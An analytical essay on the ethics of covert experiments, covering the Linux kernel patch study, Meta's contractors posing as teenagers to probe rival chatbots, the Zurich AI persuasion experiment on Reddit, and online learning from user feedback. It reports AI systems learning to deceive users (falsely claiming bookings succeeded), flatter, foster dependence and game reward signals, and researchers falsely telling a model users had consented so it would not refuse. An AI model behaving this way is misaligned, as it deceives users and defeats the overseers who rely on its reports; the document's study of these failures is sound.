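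According to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, the foundation demanded, among other things, that the university's future reviews of experiments on people normally ensure the subjects' consent. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, conceding that they had studied the community without appropriate consent and approval. The IEEE S&P committee (2021) also announced changes to how the conference would handle ethical concerns. The kernel project now welcomes research on its code and public messages, but its *Researcher Guidelines* require anyone who experiments on developers to tell them everything beforehand and get each developer's explicit agreement before starting.

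Full disclosure would make it impossible to test whether maintainers notice bad code under ordinary conditions. Such tests are useful because a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could try the same trick and would not reveal it afterwards. However, the researchers had a better option than full disclosure or secrecy.

### Tests that someone has authorised

Wu and Lu said in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they could not ask the maintainers for permission, "or they would be on the lookout". Professional security testers solve this problem by getting permission from someone else. Similarly, the owner of a shoe shop can hire a stranger to pose as a customer and see whether the assistants are polite, without the assistants knowing which customer it is.

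Companies test their computer security in the same way, by hiring specialists to break in. Before a test begins, someone with authority over the systems agrees to it in writing. The agreement specifies what the testers may attack, by what methods and on which dates. It also names a person who can stop the test and whom the testers can reach at any hour. If the testers find a way into a supplier's computers, they must not use it, because the supplier has not agreed to the test.

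One LWN reader thought the anger over the Linux experiment excessive, since his own employer regularly sent staff fake phishing emails to see who would click. Another replied that somebody senior would have approved those emails, and that the staff had probably accepted such checks as a condition of their jobs. The Minnesota researchers had no approval from the Linux project, but they could have sought it from one or two of its leaders, who would have kept the secret and made sure that no flawed code got through.

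A test can treat people badly even when a manager has agreed to it. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy emailed its staff about a $650 holiday bonus, then told those who responded that they had failed a phishing test. The company had full authority to run the test but still had to apologise.

Authorisation also requires someone in charge who wants to know the answer. Linux's leaders have good reason to find out whether bad code can slip past them, but an employer who prefers white applicants has no reason to authorise a study that would expose him. So a researcher needs to ask who would want the truth hidden. If it's only the people whose work she is testing, she can get permission from their supervisor, but if the supervisor would want it hidden too, a covert audit may be the only way to find out.

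### Who can agree for an organisation

In a company, only people who already control the resources a test uses can agree to it. A head of personnel can let a researcher send invented applications to her department, because the company pays for the time her staff spend reading them. She can't consent on behalf of real applicants, so the researcher must still ensure that none of them loses an interview because of the test.

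It is harder to decide who can authorise a covert test of a public body, because its managers hold their powers on behalf of the public. The head of a benefits office can authorise a test of how her staff answer the phone. If the complaint is that she is turning eligible people away, permission should come from someone above her, such as a regulator or a public auditor. Citizens have a strong claim to know how officials treat them, which makes covert audits of public bodies easier to justify than audits of a small business. But calls from invented claimants can also make those citizens wait longer for help.

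In a volunteer community, a leader may decide which code to accept, but he has no right to commit the other members' free time to an experiment. In the Linux case, his approval would have prevented most of the harm, but the people who read the emails still wouldn't have consented. Consulting the members helps, but it can't replace their consent either. It would be better for maintainers to sign up for occasional tests in the coming year without knowing the dates, as the shop's customers could, because they would then have agreed for themselves. Under the Linux kernel's guidelines, sending someone a patch counts as interacting with him. The guidelines could allow for these tests by treating such an agreement as enough disclosure.

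### Meta's test of rival chatbots

In 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had been secretly testing other companies' chatbots. Hundreds of contractors created accounts with ages under 18 and wrote to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, posing as teenagers, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, a summary of WIRED's findings. In one round, which ended in August 2025, they sent more than 45,000 messages and recorded the answers in spreadsheets. The project was still running in April 2026.

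Many of the messages were designed to draw out answers that the chatbots should refuse to give. In one, a contractor posed as a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills, and in another as a girl who wanted to hide an eating disorder from her parents. One spreadsheet held 3,748 messages, hundreds of them about suicide and self-harm.

Meta did not deny any of this. In a statement printed in Mint's *Meta contractors posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini*, it called such testing "a responsible, industry-standard practice" and said that it doesn't train its own AI on the results of comparisons with competitors. None of the three companies had approved the test. Character.AI said the test broke its terms of service, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was looking into it. According to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, Google said that its own checks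 showed Gemini's answers followed its policies, but that it couldn't tell whether Meta had broken its terms.

A company's terms of service shouldn't decide whether outsiders may test its products covertly. OpenAI's terms forbid safety testing that it hasn't asked for, and if that settled the matter, outsiders could check what its chatbot tells children only when the company asked them to. An employer could likewise escape audits by adding "no test applications" to his advertisements. Testers also have good reason to pose as teenagers, because a company that recognised a tester's account could make its chatbot more careful with that account than with a real child's.

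The contractors were the people most clearly harmed. IBTimes UK's *Meta Secretly Paid Workers to Pose as Teenagers to Target Rival AI* quotes one as saying, "I've seen a lot of things I wish I hadn't while doing this job." Others feared that they might cause a chatbot to produce sexual material about children. Most of the messages presumably reached only a machine, so the test may have taken little of the rivals' staff time. But if a company employs people to investigate signs that a child is in danger, thousands of false alarms could distract them from a real one.

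Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, looked at some of the messages. She told WIRED that safety can become "a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices" in cases like this, and complained that Meta had kept the results from the public. Meta may have wanted both to make its own chatbot safer and to learn its rivals' weaknesses, so its account and its critics' can both be true, though The Next Web concludes that they can't.

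What Meta did with the answers matters more than its motives. If a rival's chatbot told a 13-year-old how to hide an eating disorder, the rival needed to know so that it could fix the fault, and parents needed to know too. Nothing in the reports suggests that Meta told either of them. Bertrand and Mullainathan published their findings, so anyone harmed by discrimination could use them. A company that looks for dangers to children in its rivals' products but keeps the results to itself can't defend its secrecy on grounds of child safety.

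### A checklist for covert audits

A tester should be able to answer these questions before she contacts anyone.

1. **What does the institution owe, and to whom?** Fair hiring and the safety of children are duties to other people. Curiosity about how an organisation reacts to a strange email is not enough.
2. **Who could give permission without spoiling the test?** If someone in authority would want to know the result, she should ask that person first. She should go ahead without permission only if the people who could give it are the ones she suspects.
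3. **Has the recipient invited this kind of message?** A job application passes. A false legal deadline doesn't, and neither does code meant to do damage.
4. **How many hours will it take, and whose?** She should try the message on a few people like the recipients, work out the cost to the most worried of them as well as the average, and send as few as will answer the question.
5. **Who outside the team has approved it, and who can stop it?** A board's ruling that the study has no human subjects is not approval.
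6. **What happens to people who aren't being tested?** Real applicants should keep their interviews, and nobody should end up using flawed code.
7. **Who will get the results?** They should go to the people the failure harms and to those who can correct it, without naming the clerk who happened to open the email.

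## The AI persuasion experiment on Reddit, judged step by step

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to argue with people on the discussion site Reddit without telling anyone there. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum with nearly four million members, where people post opinions they accept may be wrong and others try to change their minds. If a reply changes a poster's view, the poster gives its author a "delta", after the Greek letter that stands for change.

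Researchers may sometimes test employers secretly because employers owe applicants a fair hearing. That justification doesn't apply to the members of r/ChangeMyView, who were private people and owed the researchers nothing.

### How the researchers ran it

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an abstract they circulated anonymously. Their software first dropped posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions.

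- **Generic.** The AI models saw only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalised.** Another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed his gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The models that wrote the replies received these guesses.
- **Community-aligned.** A model with extra training on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply.

For each post, the models produced 16 possible replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a team member then read the reply to make sure it wasn't harmful or unethical. The software posted it after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours, which made it look more like a person had typed it.

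The forum bans undisclosed AI text and bots. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes a note in which the researchers admitted breaking this rule and apologised, but said the subject was important enough to justify it. One of the forum's moderators said the accounts had also broken Reddit's own rule against misleading impersonation.

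The researchers even gave false information to the model that profiled users. In instructions printed in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they told it that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. No user had consented, and the researchers presumably wrote this to stop the model from refusing. If they had said the same to a student assistant, they would have tricked him into helping with something he might have objected to.

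### Survivors and shelter workers who didn't exist

Many of the replies included an invented life story. In a discussion of sexual violence against men, one account claimed to be a man whom a 22-year-old woman had abused when he was 15. Another criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces all three. The Decoder adds an account that posed as a former surrogate mother and another that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. The team said they checked every reply. If they did, somebody read and approved each of these.

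In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) tried to measure how common such claims were by analysing 1,532 of the AI comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. A language model labelled whether each comment referred to characteristics such as the other person's race, religion or job, and whether the AI claimed an identity of its own.

| Label | Comments | Share |
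|---|---|---|
| Refers to an identity ("targeting") | 707 | 46.1% |
| Claims an identity ("adoption") | 657 | 42.9% |
| Either or both | 1,030 | 67.2% |

The targeting label also covers comments that only mention a group, such as teenagers or American tourists. The 67.2 percent therefore overstates the share of comments that lied about who wrote them or were tailored to a reader. The 42.9 percent is more informative, because an AI has no job, race or childhood, and any claim to have one is false. Jaidka and Ahmed checked the identity labels on only 100 comments, though they found no systematic errors. Even if one label in ten were wrong, the accounts would have made nearly 600 false claims about themselves.

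The released comments aren't labelled by condition, so nobody can use them to check whether the personalised replies contained more invented material. Jaidka and Ahmed also report that the AI accounts appealed to authority and personal experience far more than human members do. That comparison is rougher, because they took the human figures from earlier studies of the forum rather than from the same discussions.

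Their total of 1,532 comments is 251 short of the 1,783 that The Decoder gives for the whole experiment. They don't explain the gap, though deleted comments may account for some of it. The archive may also include comments that other members never saw. The researchers said they had started 34 accounts but that Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks, which means it hid their posts from everyone else (Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Comments from 33 accounts appear in the archive. If these all belong to the original 34, at least 20 of the 33 had been shadow-banned.

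### What 137 deltas measure

The accounts received 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7 percent. The researchers reported higher rates of 18 percent for personalised replies, 17 percent for generic ones and 9 percent for community-aligned ones, compared with 3 percent for human members.

The difference comes mostly from the number of posts in the denominator. The abstract covers 1,061 posts, because the experiment was still running when the researchers wrote it. They then excluded every post that had since been deleted, which left 478. If the three conditions were about the same size, those 478 posts produced roughly 70 deltas.

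| What is counted | Deltas | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI comments | 137 | 1,783 | 7.7% |
| Posts kept in the abstract | about 70 | 478 | about 15% |
| All posts in the abstract, if no deleted post gave a delta | about 70 | 1,061 | about 7% |
| Direct replies by human members | | | 2.7% |

None of these rates is clearly the right one. Someone who deletes his post may have lost interest in the discussion and was probably unlikely to award a delta, so leaving out deleted posts could inflate the AI's rate. The researchers don't say whether they left them out when they calculated the human rate. On the other hand, the 1,783 comments may include some that the shadow bans hid, and counting those would lower the AI's rate because a hidden comment can't win a delta. The AI probably did beat the average human reply, but the "six times" figure depends heavily on which posts and comments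 one counts.

The human rate also includes replies that people wrote in a few seconds, while each AI reply was the best of 16. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individual members who had posted at least 30 comments in a year. The personalised replies did better than 99 percent of those members.

The personalised and generic replies were almost equally successful. Allowing for the margin of error, the success rate was 13 to 25 percent for personalised replies and 12 to 23 percent for generic ones. Guessing people's ethnicity and politics was the most intrusive part of the experiment, but it made no detectable difference.

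A delta is better evidence than a click because the poster has to say publicly that a reply made them reconsider. But it can mark a small concession. In an example in the abstract, someone who wants higher pay for teachers of subjects in high demand gives a delta to a member who suggests paying all teachers more. He may still want extra pay for physics teachers. Deltas also don't show whether the new opinion lasted, whether silent readers changed their minds, or whether a bad argument made someone more stubborn.

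### What the ethics committee could do

The Zurich committee had reviewed the Reddit experiment as one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. It called the experiment "exceptionally challenging". According to the university's statement to 404 Media, the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed it. They wrote in their abstract that the committee had approved the study.

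The researchers could not have followed the third recommendation and still run this experiment, because the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. If the committee had been able to enforce its advice, the study would have been stopped. Instead, the researchers treated the advice as permission, much as the journal that published the Facebook study treated Cornell's decision not to review that study as approval.

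The moderators also accused the researchers of switching to personalised arguments during the project without asking for a new review. If that is true, the committee never assessed the profiling. The researchers defended the profiling by saying they had used only broad characteristics and protected people's privacy. The Decoder found that this account didn't fully match the plan the researchers had registered beforehand.

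The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university before telling the members on 26 April. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but judged the risks minimal and declined to block publication because "suppressing publication is not proportionate" to the importance of the findings, according to Retraction Watch.

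Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned all the accounts. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised an investigation, stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments. Blonski, a data protection official, told SWI swissinfo.ch that she first had to work out whether to investigate the university or individual researchers. She was concerned that the profiling might have broken the law.

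Sen and colleagues write that the critics brought legal action, but 404 Media reported only that Reddit was considering it. Jaidka and Ahmed's 2026 account mentions the warning, the bans and the withdrawal of the draft, but no lawsuit or further penalty. The university has kept the researchers' names private, although the researchers took less care with the privacy of the people whose age, ethnicity and politics they guessed.

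### The researchers' defence

In a statement quoted by Ho, the researchers argued that experiments with consent can't show how people behave "when unaware of persuasive attempts". Volunteers who know they are in a study may be more guarded, or may say what they think the researchers want to hear. A foreign government or a fraudster who puts AI accounts on a forum won't announce it, so the members will read the comments without suspicion.

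The researchers also chose a forum whose members ask strangers to change their minds. They replied to whatever people posted rather than pushing a cause, and their 10 to 15 comments a day were a tiny share of the forum's 7,000. If four months of checked comments could help platforms protect millions of people from unchecked ones, most of those people would probably think the experiment was worthwhile.

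The researchers are right that some things are hard to learn openly. An experiment with volunteers can't show whether a busy forum notices AI accounts. The researchers reported that no member raised the possibility that AI was posting, and took this as a sign of how well networks of AI accounts might blend in. But they didn't mention in the abstract that Reddit had hidden 21 of their 34 accounts within two weeks. A hostile government using similar accounts would have faced the same bans, whatever prompted them.

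### Whether they could have asked

Telling someone that a particular reply came from an AI would have spoiled the measurement. But, like the psychologist in the shoe shop, the researchers could have asked for volunteers months ahead, telling them only that some replies over the winter might come from AI accounts. The results in the abstract are based on only 478 posts, so the researchers might have found enough volunteers in a forum of nearly four million people, though they would have had to wait longer for them to post.

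The moderators would have had to agree, because other members would also read the comments. They say they would have refused the study as it was, but that doesn't make asking impracticable. As a reader commented under Retraction Watch's report, "They will say no" is never an acceptable reason for not getting consent. The moderators might also have accepted a different study, since they have helped many researchers who approached them first.

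The bioethicist Samia Hurst, who sits on Switzerland's national ethics commission, compares the moderators to school administrators, whom researchers approach before studying pupils. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she says she would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing that let participants withdraw their data. She also thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. The university considered the risks minimal, but it had not asked anyone who believed the invented survivor was real.

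Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen these personas if she had reviewed the plan. That is a fair excuse for the committee, but not for the researchers, who said they had read every comment.

### Lies that weren't being tested

The researchers lied in two ways. They let members believe that a person had written each reply, and many of the replies gave that person a false history.

Hiding the AI was arguably necessary to see how people respond when they don't suspect one. The false personal histories were unnecessary, because none of the three conditions tested their effect. The researchers could have told the models not to claim personal experience and rejected replies that still did. They would still have learned whether AI arguments earn more deltas than human ones, and whether profiling helps.

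They would also have learned it more reliably. A reply from the supposed shelter worker may have won its delta because the argument was good or because the poster trusted a shelter worker. A human member willing to lie about his life might also do much better than 3 percent. If a realistic test needs invented identities because hostile accounts would use them, the researchers should have compared replies with and without them, and started with invented experiences less serious than rape.

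The personas were also manipulative on most accounts of manipulation, for the same reasons as the false landlord in the rent debate. It matters who is speaking when the speaker's experience is itself the evidence. Someone discussing how male victims feel about abuse sensibly gives extra weight to a man who says it happened to him, but can't check whether it did. The objection that everybody on Reddit uses a pseudonym, and that an argument is good or bad whoever makes it, therefore works only for arguments that don't rest on personal experience, such as one about tax rates.

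Correcting the lie for such a person means telling him which account deceived him and that its story was false. The members instead learned of the experiment from the moderators' public post and a list of account names. The researchers knew which posts they had replied to, so they could have written to each poster.

The experiment also harmed the forum itself. Its moderator Logan MacGregor told Ho that he had left most other social media because it was so toxic, and had found a "safe human place" in r/ChangeMyView. He felt violated by the experiment. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Members who suspect that survivors' stories come from software may dismiss true ones.

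### What volunteers can show

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked a similar question with people who had agreed to take part. The researchers, based mainly at Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a partner, and rated it again. The researchers didn't reveal whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

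The human persuaders had money at stake. They included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and fundraisers who talk to strangers for a living.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | How much further the AI shifted people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
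| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In another condition, the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It then did no better than the coached debaters, but it was still about twice as persuasive as ordinary people. This is close to what the Zurich team wanted to know, because an AI account can't pass for human on a forum if it answers every message with 300 words in under a second.

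Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI probably succeeded because it made more factual claims. It averaged about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave nearly 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

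In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants in the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Counting deltas would not have shown this decline. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. That partly answers the Zurich team's objection to using volunteers.

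But these participants had signed up, and they gave a stranger their attention for a median of 14 minutes. People who would never join such a study may respond differently, and forum users can scroll past a comment. The experiments also can't show what happens when several AI accounts support one another in front of an audience.

Researchers can mislead volunteers further than this without hiding the study. Participants in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) took a quiz while someone tried to influence their answers, and learned only at the end whether it had been a person or an AI. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the AI had a secret incentive to steer people's decisions. A review board approved the study and the participants consented. The researchers kept extreme and illegal harms out of the scenarios and told participants about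 the incentive afterwards. Studies like these can measure how well hidden influence works on volunteers, but not how often it works on people who are at home and busy with something else.

### Old posts and willing forums

A cheaper approach is to use discussions that are already over. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView without experimenting on the members. Researchers can have an AI answer old posts, then pay readers to compare its answers with the human replies that won deltas. They can test many versions, including ones with invented identities, without anyone mistaking them for a real person's story.

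The paid readers don't hold the original poster's view, though, so they can say which reply seems more convincing but not whether it would have changed the poster's mind. The poster also can't argue back. A model may have read the old discussion during training, which could help it reproduce the reply that won. This is a real concern for OpenAI, which trains its models on Reddit's content. The people who wrote the old posts did not agree to this use of their posts, but nobody is deceiving them.

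| Design | What it can measure | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Secret replies on a live forum | Reactions of people who suspect nothing | Lasting change, or the effect on people who don't answer |
| Conversations with volunteers | Size, causes and duration of the change | People who would refuse, or ordinary distracted reading |
| AI answers to old posts | Which arguments readers find convincing | Whether the original poster would change his mind |
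| Forum members who sign up months ahead | Reactions in a real forum, without much suspicion at the time | Members who don't sign up |

Reddit is the obvious partner for testing whether a forum can spot AI accounts. If the moderators agreed, it could authorise a test, as companies do for their own computer security. The accounts could argue about tax or films without claiming any personal history. Members would still read some comments without knowing that an AI wrote them, so the forum should tell them beforehand that such tests happen and afterwards which accounts were involved. If members object when they hear about the tests, the forum shouldn't run them.

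## AI systems that experiment on their users as they run

The Zurich researchers chose their forum, defined three conditions and said they had read every reply. Some AI systems run similar comparisons that no researcher has chosen. These systems vary what people see, record the reactions and adjust what they do next, sometimes millions of times a day.

Such a system must repeatedly choose between using the option that has worked best so far, which computer scientists call exploitation, and trying another one to learn more about it, which they call exploration. A system that never explores can get stuck. If "Free delivery" happened to sell three pairs of shoes on the first morning and "Delivered by Friday" sold none, the shop's software would show "Free delivery" for ever.

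The simplest way to balance the two is the epsilon-greedy rule. Epsilon (ε) is the share of choices that the system makes at random, say 0.1. The rule works like this in the shoe shop.

1. For each message, the software keeps the share of customers who ordered after seeing it.
2. When a customer arrives, it draws a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is below ε, it picks one of the messages at random. Otherwise it shows the message with the highest share so far.
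4. It scores the result as 1 for an order and 0 for none, then updates that message's share: new share = old share + (result − old share) / n, where n is the number of customers who have now seen the message.

If a system picks between two messages at random for 10 percent of customers (ε = 0.1) and sends everyone else the leading message, the leading message goes to 95 percent of customers and the other to 5 percent. Computer scientists call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the gambler who has to find out which slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", pays best while paying for every pull.

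A good argument for experimenting this way is that fewer people see the weaker message. An ordinary A/B test on a million customers shows it to 500,000 of them. With ε at 0.01, the software would show the weaker message to only about 5,000 in every million customers once it had found the better one.

Each exploratory choice is still a small covert experiment. Somebody at the shop set the exploration rate ε and wrote both messages, but nobody decided that a particular customer should get the weaker one, and no review board considered it. *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016), an early warning about such systems, argued that autonomous experimentation has distinct risks that the controversy over platforms like Facebook had not brought out, and that it affects services many people depend on, such as transport and healthcare.

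Systems built on language models can explore without an explicit ε. They usually draw each reply at random from many possible ones, so if a company trains the model on the replies people liked, the random variation serves as exploration. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe this openly in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Their company makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests what a programmer might type next and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The model behaves partly at random, and training makes the suggestions that programmers accept more likely.

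In a simplified version of their rule, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average. The model therefore scores best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Training the model by experimenting on programmers all day led to what most people would call an improvement. It made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28 percent larger share of them.

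### A million conversations a day

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and a thumbs-up counts as success. It can reply in a plain style that answers the question, or in one that fosters dependence by telling people that the chatbot understands them better than their friends do and that they should check with it before deciding anything.

Two percent of users are susceptible to the second style. Of these, 90 percent approve of it, compared with 40 percent of other users. In both groups, 60 percent approve of the plain style.

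| Who gets which style | Approvals from the 20,000 susceptible | Approvals from the other 980,000 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the dependent style | 18,000 | 392,000 | 41% |
| Everyone gets the plain style | 12,000 | 588,000 | 60% |
| Susceptible users get the dependent style, others the plain one | 18,000 | 588,000 | 60.6% |

A manager who tested the two styles on everybody would immediately drop the dependent one, and a system that kept a single score for each style would do the same. But a system that reads users' traits keeps separate scores for different kinds of people, and will choose the dependent style for those 20,000 conversations every day.

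The system would find this out within a day. With ε at 0.01, it makes 10,000 random choices a day. Half of them produce the dependent style, and about 100 of those replies go to susceptible users. Ninety of these users approve, compared with about 60 if they had received the plain style. Chance typically changes such a count by about five, much less than this difference of 30.

The system may only have found that the second style does well with users who write long messages after midnight, without anyone telling it to look for lonely or gullible people. The manager sees approval rise from 60 to 60.6 percent, which looks like a small success.

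### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this pattern in a real language model, using other language models to play the users and supply the feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model that its makers had trained to be safe. After each round, they trained it towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

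| Simulated conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot that he is tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Encourage him |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking worked, or talk him out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals his opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

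In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only some users reward it. When 2 percent did, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. The background descriptions of the 2 percent included hints that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

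Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, but neither fully worked. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on public tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about the ticket and instead learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

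The simulated users had instructions to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can do if a few real people would reward it, but not how many would. The researchers admit that one of the four situations, the advice about trying something harmful, was unrealistic.

### What real users have added

Since then, companies have published results from training on real people's reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked on Meta's chatbot, whose users can put a heart on a reply. They trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained versions of the chatbot partly to produce replies that the model rated likely to get one. They randomly assigned users to the ordinary version, a moderately trained one or an aggressively trained one, and each version received at least a million prompts.

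The aggressive version received 28 percent more hearts. Since only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, this comes to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The developers' measure of helpfulness fell by 16 percent for the aggressive version and 4 percent for the moderate one, though they describe helpfulness as largely maintained.

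The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye for no reason. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one, and the share of the chatbot's replies containing the word rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent. This confirms that a model trained on users' reactions can exploit a flaw in how a company measures them, though here the flaw pushed people out of the conversation rather than making them more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers broke their results down by type of conversation, not by type of user, so it's unclear from the test whether the model treated vulnerable people differently.

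A model trained on programmers' reactions has learned similar tricks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company behind Tab retrains a larger coding model, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. At first, the training ignored any example in which the model issued a faulty command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed both tricks and changed the scoring.

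They argue that real users make cheating harder, because people trying to get work done are unforgiving. That is plausible for programmers, who find out when their code doesn't run. But someone whose chatbot wrongly assures him that he was right to stop speaking to his brother gets no comparable sign that the chatbot was wrong.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) supports this distinction. Participants talked to an AI model about a real conflict from their past. A sycophantic model, one that flatters people and agrees too readily, left them surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The harm was therefore not confined to a gullible 2 percent, and the people affected would have been poor judges of it because they also trusted the model more.

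The latest evidence suggests that people do not simply reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgments about pairs of AI replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. The preference was often strongest where agreeing was right, for example because the user was factually correct.

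Information about the user had a clearer effect. When the researchers put a matching profile of an invented user directly before his message, the rate at which 14 models wrongly agreed with him rose by about seven points on average. Chat from a different invented person also raised the rate, so the models were not just responding to who the user was. The models weren't learning from users as they went, and nobody showed that they singled out vulnerable people. But the result makes personalisation look like a more important risk than a general human taste for flattery.

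### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, scores that make some replies more likely and others less. These scores reflect qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

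Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, which looked good, and an A/B test with a small number of users. In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they preferred and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and launched the model.

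OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

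The A/B test could not have been much of a safeguard, because it partly counted thumbs-up ratings, which the training had partly pushed the model to earn. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not that the replies were good for people. An independent measure would have been more useful, such as whether users who acted on the advice regretted it a week later.

People at OpenAI decided to switch GPT-4o to the winning version after colleagues had warned them. An epsilon-greedy system makes that switch automatically. If a system retrains and releases itself several times a day, people may not have time to make such a judgment.

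### Manipulation that nobody planned

OpenAI did not set out to make a model that flatters users, and nobody in the million-conversation example wants lonely people to become dependent, so it is unclear whether such a system manipulates anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests four things to examine. The table applies them to the style that encourages dependence, first when a susceptible user gets it by chance and then after the system has learned to choose it.

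| Criterion | Meaning | First random use | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour increases the system's reward in training | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | The system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective | No | Disputed |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | Yes | Yes |
| Harm | She would have been better off without it | Perhaps slightly | Yes, if dependence is bad for her |

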